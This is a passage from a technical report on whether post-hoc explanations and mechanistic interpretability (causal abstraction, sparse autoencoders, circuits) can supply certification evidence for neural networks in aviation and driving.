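Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy the first two assumptions. Under these assumptions, no rule for answering such questions from the scores alone can do better than guessing in the worst case. A rule's guaranteed detection rate is never higher than the false-alarm rate its user must allow for.

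In the invented detector, for example, the output is flat near full contrast and movement, so a small change in contrast has no effect there. Integrated gradients still gives contrast a score of 1/3, because the score depends on how the output rises between the baseline and the input. A designer could change that rise to give contrast almost any score without changing the detector's behaviour near the input. An assessor therefore cannot conclude from a positive score that raising an input would raise the output, or from a score of zero that the model ignores the input.

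The guarantee concerns the worst model in the family, and real training might never produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image experiments used single pixels as inputs, so larger patches might give different results.

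Despite the theorem, common methods work for linear models, and the gradient correctly describes sufficiently small changes. An assessor can also run the model repeatedly to answer a precise question, such as whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. At 100 runs a second, this takes less than four minutes.

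The work required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the approach cannot cover a whole image pixel by pixel. But it produces a measurement with a stated error rate, which fits the FAA's request for evidence on sensitivity better than a heat map does.

### When the applicant supplies the explanation

People can alter an explanation without changing the model's predictions. Krishna and colleagues cite demonstrations of this for LIME and SHAP, and Adebayo and colleagues (2018) cite others for saliency maps. Retesting the predictions would not reveal the change, so a reassuring explanation from an applicant is weaker evidence than the same explanation produced independently.

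An honest applicant can also mislead an assessor through the choices made in producing an explanation. Integrated gradients needs a baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues found that changing it affected the results, with no way to know in advance which baseline was right. The applicant also chooses the method, the images and the measure of similarity. If a team tries several combinations and submits the one that looks most sensible, the assessor sees a selected result, much like the test score of a model picked because it did best on the test images.

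The remedy is similar to the independence that DO-178C requires from Level B upward. The applicant and the assessor agree on the method and settings before anyone produces explanations. The assessor then receives the frozen model, runs the explanation software on images they choose, and repeats the randomisation and deletion tests. For a more critical function, the assessor could also have someone train a copy of the model with a hidden defect and see whether the applicant's analysts find it. This requires an extra training run, but it tests the people and the procedure as well as the method.

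### The case for explanations as a debugging aid

Engineers may reasonably reply that a debugging tool does not have to prove anything. LIME, for example, showed that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them, a well-known case that Adebayo and colleagues cite in their 2022 paper. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

Suppose a saliency map suggests that a stop-sign detector relies on the pole. An engineer can photograph signs on walls and see whether the detector misses them. If it does, the engineer has found a real fault, whether or not the map was faithful. The 2022 experiments support this use when the clue is visible, the engineer already suspects it, the image contains it, and the explanation concerns the class linked to it.

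In this example, the test on the walls is the evidence for certification, and the map was only a reason to run it. An applicant can reasonably describe how explanations guided the search for faults, as long as a separate test confirms each finding. Maps that show nothing suspicious are weak evidence that the network has no faults. Some researchers who find this unsatisfactory have proposed explanations with formal guarantees. Others, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, have proposed models that are designed to be readable by people.

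### Which purposes an explanation can serve

Even an explanation that passes the tests contributes unevenly to EASA's three goals and the five jobs of a trace.

| Purpose | Contribution of a tested post-hoc explanation |
|---|---|
| EASA: strengthen the link between input and output | Some, for the outputs that someone has examined |
| EASA: detect remaining bias | Useful for a visible bias that someone already suspects |
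| EASA: show the absence of unintended behaviours | Very little, since people missed planted defects |
| Trace: show that every requirement is implemented | None beyond what the tests show |
| Trace: show that every part is justified | None, because the scores belong to inputs |
| Trace: show where a fault lies | A region of the image, but no place in the network |
| Trace: show what a change affects | Little, because scores can differ between equally good networks |
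| Trace: let an independent reviewer check | Some, if the reviewer has the model and can repeat the analysis |

Better versions of these methods could improve several rows, but not the one on justifying every part. A perfect saliency map of the stop-sign detector would still describe pixels, so a reviewer could not use it to find the weights that respond to poles. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) contrasts LIME and SHAP with mechanistic interpretability on this point.

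## Tracing a requirement to parts of a network

To find the weights that respond to poles, an engineer has to look inside the stop-sign detector. One way of doing this comes close to what a code reviewer does with a trace. The engineer writes down how the network should reach its answer, proposes which parts carry out each step, and tests the proposal by swapping activations (the numbers that neurons output) between two inputs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the swaps precisely. The whole procedure runs as follows:

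1. Write the intended design as a small causal model, meaning a few named variables and a rule for how each depends on the others.
2. Propose which parts of the network carry each variable.
3. Run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of the parts that carry one variable.
4. Run it on another input, the base, but overwrite those parts with the recorded activations.
5. Make the same swap in the design and check that the two outputs agree.

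Activation patching means overwriting activations to see how the output changes. When the new values come from another input, as they do here, it is called an interchange intervention.

### A network that passes every test but fails the trace

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tiny network that computes a logical "and". To give its inputs a meaning, suppose that a car should brake if there is a stop sign ahead and the car is moving. The inputs `sign` and `moving` are each 1 or 0, and the network has two neurons:

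```
A = 0.45 × sign + 0.05 × moving
B = 0.05 × sign + 0.50 × moving
brake if A + B > 1
```

The sum exceeds 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the network passes all four possible tests. The obvious proposal is that A carries `sign` and B carries `moving`.

In another case, the base run has a stationary car at a stop sign, and the source run has a moving car with no sign ahead. A is 0.45 in the base run, and B is 0.50 in the source run. If the engineer copies that value of B into the base run, the design predicts braking, because there is now a sign and the car is moving. But the network's sum is only 0.95, so it does not brake.

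The proposal fails because each neuron also carries a little of the other variable, and the network needs those small amounts to exceed the threshold. Swapping each of the two variables across the 16 ordered pairs of inputs gives 32 swaps, and the network and the design differ on six of them.

The disagreement is harmless here because the tests covered every input. Nobody can test every input to a camera network, so a reviewer would like to use the design to predict the network's behavior on untested images. A design that fails the swaps gives no good basis for such predictions.

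However, a failed swap doesn't always indicate a fault. No real input gives A = 0.45 and B = 0.50, so the swap put the network in a state it would never reach in service. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) reports a similar criticism of a cruder kind of patching, which sets activations to zero whether or not they are ever zero in normal use.

### Causal abstraction as refinement

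A design is a causal abstraction of a network if every swap agrees. In symbols, for every base *b*, source *s* and variable *V*:

swap(D, b, s, V) = τ(swap(N, b, s, P(V)))

Here *D* is the design, *N* is the network and *P(V)* is the set of parts that should carry *V*. The function τ translates the network's output into the design's terms, for example from "a sum above 1" to "brake". *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) states a stricter version of the condition, which must hold for every intervention on the network's parts.

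Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that agree. For the braking network, it is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to measure faithfulness. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs, so researchers normally test a random sample.

This resembles the step from design to code in DO-178C. In both cases, one person states what the implementation should compute and a reviewer checks whether it does, but for a network the reviewer has to run an experiment because nobody can read the weights. Like MC/DC, the experiment changes one condition at a time. A wrong proposal about a network usually gets a low score, which is an advantage over an ordinary trace link, since a comment such as `LLR-12.1` can stay above the wrong code for years.

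The resemblance weakens when the network has to perceive something. Geiger and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the right answer. Their design specifies what to do with the four digits but not how to recognise them, because nobody can write rules for recognising handwriting from pixels. Swaps can therefore show that part of the network holds its reading of a digit, but not that the network recognises digits in a sensible way.

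A trace of the stop-sign detector would likewise end at a variable such as `sign`, so it could miss the detector's reliance on poles in the computation that produces that variable. The engineer can partly address this by adding a variable for the pole and predicting that swapping its value won't change the detector's output.

The digit experiment also shows how much the score depends on the inputs. After ordinary training, the network got 99.1% of its training images right but none of the test images, which put digits in positions where they had never appeared in training. Its interchange intervention accuracy was 88.8% on training images and 20.6% on test images. An assessor who measured this accuracy only on training images would have thought the network followed the design fairly well.

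Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on the swaps, using the design's output as the right answer. This raised accuracy on the test images to 93.9% and interchange intervention accuracy to 94.9%. But rearranging the digits in the training images, without changing any activations, gave 90.9% and 92.0%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from showing the network more varied combinations.

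### Why single neurons are poor units

The procedure depends on choosing the right parts. Single neurons are often unsuitable because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a particular mixture of neuron values.

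Suppose a network has to store three features in two neurons. It can space the three directions evenly, at 120 degrees to one another:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 |
| Cyclist | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Stop sign | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The neurons hold the sum of the rows for the features that are present. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's number in the feature's row, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero. Elhage and colleagues write this as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where *x* lists the features present, the columns of *W* are the directions, ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative values with zero, and the bias *b* is zero here. Before ReLU is applied, multiplying a direction by itself gives 1, and multiplying it by either of the others gives −0.5.

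A pedestrian alone therefore produces readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which rectification turns into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. With a pedestrian and a cyclist, each of their readings is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| What is present | Pedestrian reading | Cyclist reading | Stop-sign reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

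If the network reported anything above 0.6, it would pass every test that showed one object at a time but miss both a pedestrian and a cyclist when they appeared together.

The table of directions is also a trace table, and its links are many-to-many:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement to detect pedestrians | Linked | |
| Requirement to detect cyclists | Linked | Linked |
| Requirement to detect stop signs | Linked | Linked |

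Every link is correct, but the table is of little use to a reviewer. All three requirements justify neuron 1, so the reviewer can't trace it to just one. If an engineer adjusts that neuron to improve pedestrian detection, the other two features change as well. In a real network, with thousands of features, almost every cell might be filled.

Storing features this way can benefit a network because errors occur only when features appear together. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in two neurons. When the features were usually present, it stored only the two most important. It stored four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five at 90%.

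The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so two features in a larger network can interfere far less than they do in the triangle. Elhage and colleagues also caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange features that tend to occur together so that much of their interference helps. Pedestrians and cyclists often share a street, so a trained network might handle that pair better than the triangle does.

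### The search for better units

If features are directions, engineers can trace requirements to directions instead of neurons. When they already have a design, they can search for directions where swapping values between inputs changes the output as the design specifies. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) does this by rotating a layer's activations and matching each design variable to a group of the rotated directions. Without a design, engineers need a way to discover the features.

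A sparse autoencoder is the most common tool for this. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations *h* as a sum of a few directions from a longer list:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc h)), ĥ = W_dec z

The encoder W_enc scores every direction on the list, and TopK keeps only the *k* highest scores. The decoder W_dec then uses these to rebuild the activations as ĥ, which training makes as close to *h* as possible. For the triangle, a good autoencoder would learn the three directions, so a reviewer could look at the "pedestrian" direction instead of neuron 1. Someone still has to identify what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

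A sparse autoencoder shows what a layer contains but not how the network computed it. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace that layer's computation. Engineers can then follow the connections from one readable feature to the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to several later layers.

An attribution graph shows these connections for a single input. Each node is an active feature, and each arrow represents how much one feature contributed to another. The graph describes the replacement network, so researchers have to patch the original network to show that it works the same way.

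Parameter decomposition avoids a replacement network by splitting up the original weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests the idea on the toy model by Elhage and colleagues, where the right answer is known. For the triangle, the weight matrix should split into three, each containing one direction and zeros everywhere else:

W = [pedestrian, 0, 0] + [0, cyclist, 0] + [0, 0, stop sign]

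When only a pedestrian is present, an engineer can remove the other two matrices with almost no effect on the output. The decomposition is attractive for certification because the matrices add up to the deployed weights, so a reviewer could in principle ask for a justification of each one. The toy model is easy to check because its designers chose the features, but nobody has a list of the right pieces to check a camera network against.

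### What researchers have traced so far

A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together perform a task. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the best-known early examples, which come from the image classifier InceptionV1. Some neurons in its early layers respond to curves at particular angles, and later layers combine these curves into more complex shapes. Cammarata and colleagues later used their explanation to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the learned one. This is unusually good evidence because the explanation was precise enough to build from, which is the standard DO-178C sets for a low-level requirement.

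The car detector in the same network combines features for windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, as an engineer would expect. But even this very readable circuit is followed by superposition in the next layer, where the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. On their own, the 26 heads recover 87% of the model's average preference for the right name over the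 wrong one. The model also has backup heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones, so a part can have a function even if removing it changes nothing.

*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports a more complete result for a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. The researchers found that the network turns each number into angles on a circle and combines the angles using trigonometric identities. Performance collapsed when they removed the wave frequencies in their explanation, but removing the other frequencies did no harm.

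An engineer would have written something much simpler, such as adding the numbers and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So even a network that people understand almost completely may not follow the design they had in mind. The reviewer then has to either judge an unfamiliar algorithm or reject a network that gives the right answers.

In 2025, Anthropic applied attribution graphs to a much larger model, its own Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model output "Sacramento". This experiment is like the swap in the braking network, except that the researchers worked out the intermediate step from the graph instead of specifying it beforehand. They got a satisfying account for only about a quarter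 of the prompts they tried.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes most of these cases in its history of the field, but still describes a wide gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

### Driving and landing networks

Results from 2026 are closer to what a certifier would see, but weaker as traces.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) aimed their work directly at EASA's guidance. Their network finds the corners of a runway in a camera image. They split its internal activations into 512 directions, which they call atoms, using an older method related to the sparse autoencoder.

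They then sorted the atoms using images from four sources, a flight simulator and three based on satellite and aerial pictures. They classed an atom as content, such as a runway edge, if it was active about equally often in all four, and as style, such as a simulator's textures, if it was active mainly in some of them. To measure how far the output relied on each atom, they multiplied the strength of its connection to the output by its average activity. Content atoms accounted for 82% of the total.

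The method gives a reviewer atoms to inspect. The four content atoms that Valentin and colleagues display respond to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon. But the 82% figure is hard to interpret. A second version of the network, trained from scratch, scored 80% even though its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first, so the score did not distinguish the better network from the worse one. The sorting can also go wrong if all four sources share an irrelevant property, such as clear skies. Valentin and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether removing individual atoms changes the output.

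Two other studies did intervene, both on networks that plan a car's path from camera images. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder just before the stage that scores possible paths. They used gradients to estimate each feature's influence quickly, then patched the most promising features to measure their effect directly.

Researchers found that a planner's feature for a car close ahead also influences its score for obeying traffic lights. Cars often queue at red lights, so the planner appears to have learned a correlation. Code reviewers look for unjustified links like this. To test this one, a reviewer could show the planner a car close ahead where there is no traffic light and check whether the score changes. The researchers also found that a second planner ignores its rear camera, since removing the camera's images left the features unchanged.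 The rough equivalent in ordinary software is an input that no line of code uses.

Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed to do harm. Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the planner's overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.496, and switching off the features raised it to 0.593. The car stayed on the road more often but made less progress. Motzkus and Bernhard chose the features for their influence on the scores and did not establish what the features represent, so a developer could record that the change helped but not which requirement it served.

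*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) grouped the features of another planner by which ones were active together. The groups indicated with 98.3% accuracy whether the car had been told to go straight, turn left or turn right, which is unsurprising because the planner receives that instruction as an input. The camera image accounted for only about a third of the variation in the features, even including its combined effects with the instruction and the car's past motion.

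Their more demanding test resembles a trace. They edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which features changed. If a feature rises when a red light appears, raising it directly should make the car brake harder. The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. These links are too weak for a developer to claim that a particular feature implements braking for red lights.

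Hadad and colleagues looked for small circuits in image networks, including one for traffic signs and one for TaxiNet, a benchmark based on guiding a taxiing aircraft by camera. For TaxiNet, the usual method of checking candidate circuits on sampled inputs produced circuits of about six filters, but only 9.5% of these matched the full network throughout a small range of changes to the input. For traffic signs, 27.6% did. Circuits checked with a mathematical verifier were only slightly larger and always matched within that range. But a list of filters does not explain what each filter contributes, so even a verified circuit needs an interpretation before anyone can compare it with a requirement.

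### What a successful circuit would do for a certifier

Suppose engineers found a circuit for detecting stop signs, and its swaps agreed with a written design throughout the operational design domain. The circuit would help most with finding faults. If the detector missed a sign half hidden by leaves, an engineer could check whether the `sign` variable had the wrong value or whether a later step had failed to use it.

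The circuit would also make review more independent, because a reviewer with the frozen weights, the design and the list of proposed parts could repeat the swaps on new images. It would show that the network reaches the right answers in the intended way, which would add to the evidence from tests that developers implemented the requirement.

A circuit would be less useful for justifying every part of the network. It gives a reason for the parts it includes, but parts outside it could cause unwanted behaviour, and engineers would have to measure separately how much it leaves out. After retraining, the features may have moved, as Salay and colleagues warned, so engineers would have to locate them again. They could keep the design and rerun the same swaps, much as programmers rerun tests after a change, but they could not use the circuit to work out in advance which tests to skip.

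Researchers found nearly all of the circuits described above by starting with a trained network and working out what it was doing, whereas a code trace starts with a requirement. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which has the same limitation. Recovering the source code shows what a program does, but not whether anyone asked for it. Researchers may also be tempted to adjust their description until it fits the network, and agreement between the two would then be weak evidence that the network is right.

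Valentin and colleagues recognise the gap, and one of the steps they list towards evidence fit for certification is a formal specification of which atoms should count as content. Developers could start more modestly by writing down, before training, a few variables that matter to the requirement and predicting the result of each swap. For a stop-sign detector, swapping the face of the sign should change the answer, but swapping the pole or the wall behind it should not. Developers can write these predictions without knowing how to recognise a sign from pixels, and a reviewer can trace each one to the requirement before the network exists.

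## Measuring how much an explanation covers and whether it is the only one

Swapping activations tests only the parts of a network that someone has proposed for a role. A code reviewer must trace every line to a requirement, so the stray maintenance check in the altitude function stood out because it traced to none. An assessor who receives a circuit for stop signs similarly needs to know how much of the detector it leaves out, and whether a different circuit would have passed the same tests.

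### Measures of coverage

Most coverage figures come from replacement networks, the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that stand in for part of the original. Researchers report several kinds.

| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Variance explained | How closely the replacement rebuilds the activations, compared with always guessing their average |
| Loss recovered | How much of the original's performance survives when the replacement takes over |
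| Outputs matched | The share of inputs on which the answer stays the same |
| Size of the error terms | How much of an attribution graph runs through corrections that nobody has labelled |
| Satisfying accounts | The share of inputs on which researchers judged that the graph explained the answer |

The first two have formulas:

variance explained = 1 − mean‖h − ĥ‖² / mean‖h − h̄‖²

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_replaced) / (L_removed − L_original)

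*h* is a layer's activations, ĥ is the replacement's version of them and h̄ is their average. *L* is the loss, the average error that training tries to reduce. Suppose a network's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the replacement and 6.0 when engineers set the layer's output to zero. The replacement recovers 3.8 of the 4.0 increase, or 95%. If they instead set the output to its average value, the loss might rise only to 3.0, and the same replacement would recover 80%. A figure for loss recovered therefore means little unless the applicant says how they removed the layer.

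The figures for whole networks are modest. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on an 18-layer language model in which a cross-layer transcoder replaced every layer that processes words one at a time. The model's first choice for the next word stayed the same on only about 50% of prompts. The transcoder did not replace the attention layers, so even a perfect match would have left them unexplained.

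Attribution graphs avoid the mismatch by adding error terms that correct the replacement model's errors on a given prompt. With these corrections and the original attention patterns, the replacement matches the original model exactly by construction, so the match doesn't measure how much the graph explains. The share of prompts with a satisfying explanation is more informative, though it depends on the researchers' own judgement. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was about a quarter.

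Some 2026 results on driving look better. The planner that Motzkus and Bernhard studied kept 95% of its overall driving score after they inserted a sparse autoencoder at a single point. But errors build up when engineers replace many layers. If each of 18 replacements independently changed the answer on 4% of inputs, and no two changes cancelled out, only 48% of the answers would stay the same.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. Variance explained and loss recovered measure only how well the first step went. A feature can help rebuild the activations perfectly even if its label is wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S, which may not activate on "short"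 because a more specific feature for that word activates instead. A "stop sign" feature could likewise fail to activate on signs half hidden by leaves, and a reviewer who relied on the label would wrongly think that the network had missed them.

### Why 95% explained differs from 95% code coverage

If tests reach 95% of a program's statements, the coverage tool lists the rest, and the developer has to find out why the tests missed each one. A replacement network that explains 95% of the variance comes with no such list, and the unexplained 5% could be a slight error on every input or a large error on a few.

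Rare behaviour barely affects the share of variance explained. Suppose the activations of a stop-sign detector have a variance of 100 units, measured as the average squared distance from their mean. In training, the detector has learned to ignore signs that carry a certain sticker. The feature for the sticker has a squared strength of 50 but appears in only one image in 10,000, so it contributes 50 / 10,000 = 0.005 units, or 0.005% of the variance. An autoencoder could miss this feature entirely and still explain more than 99.99% of the variance.

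Autoencoder training also does little to favor such a feature, because learning common patterns reduces the total error much more. Loss recovered and outputs matched are also averages, so they have the same weakness. The planner's missing 5% might be a small loss of quality in every scene or a crash in a few.

Engineers can recover part of what a coverage tool provides by examining the inputs with the highest reconstruction error. If the images with stickers are among them, someone may notice what they have in common. However, this method lists inputs instead of parts, and it can only include inputs that somebody collected.

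### What a clean sample proves

Counting mismatches has an advantage over averaging errors because the count supports a claim with a stated confidence. An engineer first decides what counts as a mismatch, such as the explanation predicting a detection when the detector reports none. If 3,000 independent inputs then produce no mismatches, the mismatch rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule used for failure rates. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no mismatches would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A single mismatch would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

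That is a weak guarantee for a camera. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 0.1% means a mismatched frame every 33 seconds on average. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 3,000 frames from 100 seconds of video provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent inputs.

The limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. If half-hidden signs appear in one image in 1,000, the sample will contain about three. Agreement on all three would show only that the mismatch rate for half-hidden signs is below 63%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the engineer would need 3,000 images of half-hidden signs. Finding them in ordinary driving would take about three million images, so it makes more sense to collect them deliberately and report each important condition in the ODD separately.

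No such sample includes deliberate small changes to an input. Ladner and Althoff (2026) point out in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers usually check replacement networks only on clean data.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

High coverage would still not show that an explanation is the right one. For example, a small network might need to raise an alarm when exactly one of two sensors detects an obstacle. An engineer could design this as "either sensor, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two designs always give the same answer, but only the first has a step that checks whether both sensors detect an obstacle.

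Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute this function, known as exclusive or (XOR). One network had six neurons between its inputs and its output, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time when run alone. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates. This gave 45,543 explanations of the network in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

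They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two designs and searching for groups of neurons that passed every swap. They found such groups for both designs, which together fitted the network in 159 ways.

As the two hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

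These counts probably overstate the problem for a real detector. A circuit with a harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit, and a function of two binary inputs can test an explanation on only four input combinations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decline levelled off after four functions. But they considered only interpretations that assign each gate to a single neuron, and they skipped the denser circuits in the larger experiments, so the true counts are higher. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

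Méloux and colleagues ask whether uniqueness matters if an explanation is useful. For a certifier, the answer depends on what the explanation is used for. Any explanation that predicts well can be used to predict the network's answers on untested inputs, but finding a fault requires the right one. For example, if the alarm fails when both sensors detect an obstacle, an engineer who believes in the first design will look for the neuron that checks for both, which may not exist.

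### Features that change with the random seed

The random weights from which a sparse autoencoder starts training affect which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. When they changed only the random seed between runs, just 30% of the features recurred. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the highest scores, were less stable than an older kind that penalises large activations. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

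A later, more encouraging study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the output. The unstable ones had little effect individually, but groups of them often covered the same small region of the activation space in every run, dividing it up differently each time. A developer could therefore trace a requirement to a reproducible region even when the individual features within it change between runs.

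This helps less with rare behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that frequent, clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. A feature like the sticker one would have little effect on average and might appear in one run but not the next, although it matters more to a certifier than most stable features.

Readable features don't prove that a network has learned anything, either. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature, then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that such scores fail to separate trained networks from random ones, so the randomisation test for saliency maps is worth running here too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related control, testing whether autoencoders do better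 than random baselines.

### Scores that depend on how parts are removed

To measure the faithfulness of a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it (ablation) and see how much of the original behaviour remains. The name-completing circuit in GPT-2 small scored 87% on this test. But to get that number, the researchers had to choose whether to disable whole components or only the connections between them, whether to overwrite activations with zeros, averages or values from another sentence, and whether to treat every position in the sentence alike or separately.

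*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that these choices greatly change the score. Disabling connections gave substantially higher percentages than disabling components. When averages replaced the activations, the score rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, which is possible because some of the disabled parts may have made the right name less likely. Others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit alone assigns a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one.

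The paper concludes that if researchers had measured faithfulness differently, they might have chosen a different circuit and so explained the model differently. An 87% score therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to measure its faithfulness.

### When the mapping does the work

A more basic objection concerns the mapping between a design and a network. The braking network, which failed six of its 32 swaps when the engineer matched one variable to each neuron, shows how much depends on it. The engineer can fix this by reading the variables from mixtures of the two neurons, A and B:

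```
sign   = (0.50 × A − 0.05 × B) / 0.2225
moving = (0.45 × B − 0.05 × A) / 0.2225
```

These give exactly 1 or 0 on every real input, and all 32 swaps now pass. This mapping is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds. It seems a fair description of what the network does.

A contrived design with the same outputs computes `any` (at least one of the two inputs is present) and `one` (exactly one is present), and brakes if `any` is true and `one` is false. The network computes neither variable, but the design can still pass every swap if the engineer may use any mapping, including a lookup table. Whenever a swap makes the design predict braking, the table translates the new values into activations that add up to more than 1, so the network brakes. The swaps pass because the table does the computation. No linear mapping can make this design pass.

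Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the trick works in general. With unrestricted mappings, a network counts as implementing any algorithm for its task if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as images made of pixels can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
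- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition lets the mapping identify the input, and the third lets it select activations that produce the required answer.

The theorem only shows that such mappings exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find some by training. They used language models with random weights, which cannot do the chosen task of completing a sentence with the right name. When the mapping was a neural network, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%. An assessor who saw only that score would conclude that a random network followed the design perfectly. With linear mappings, accuracy came close to 100% only for a fully trained model, and otherwise roughly tracked how well the model could do the task.

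The obvious reply is to allow only linear mappings. In support of this, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that a linear mapping can probably find any variable that a later layer can easily read. But they don't think linearity settles the matter, because some small networks store information in ways that no linear mapping can read. They accept that an unrestricted mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm, in the minimal sense that it lets someone control the network, but they deny that every such mapping is explanatory. A good explanation should predict how the network will respond to new inputs, and a lookup table is unlikely to do that.

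Evidence from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. Their mappings passed on held-out sentences whose names had appeared in the data used to find the mappings, but agreement was low when all the names were new. Held-out data therefore needs to differ in kind from the data used to find the mapping. For a runway detector, that could mean finding the mapping with images from some airports and testing it on images from others.

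Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear mapping can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations. Suppose a planner uses one direction, which separates wet roads from dry ones, only to set the wipers, and another to control braking. A mapping that lies at 45 degrees between them makes it look as if wetness controls the brakes. Swapping the supposed wetness variable from a wet scene into a dry one moves the activations along both directions, so the car brakes.

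Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and earlier researchers had suggested that it might have a variable for carrying the one. Using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation, Sutter and colleagues found a direction that behaved like such a variable. For 27 + 64, swapping in the value from a sum with no carry changed the answer from 91 to 81. Yet the model's accuracy hardly depended on the two dimensions involved. It fell only to 98.8% when they removed those dimensions, compared with about 99.1% when they removed two random ones.

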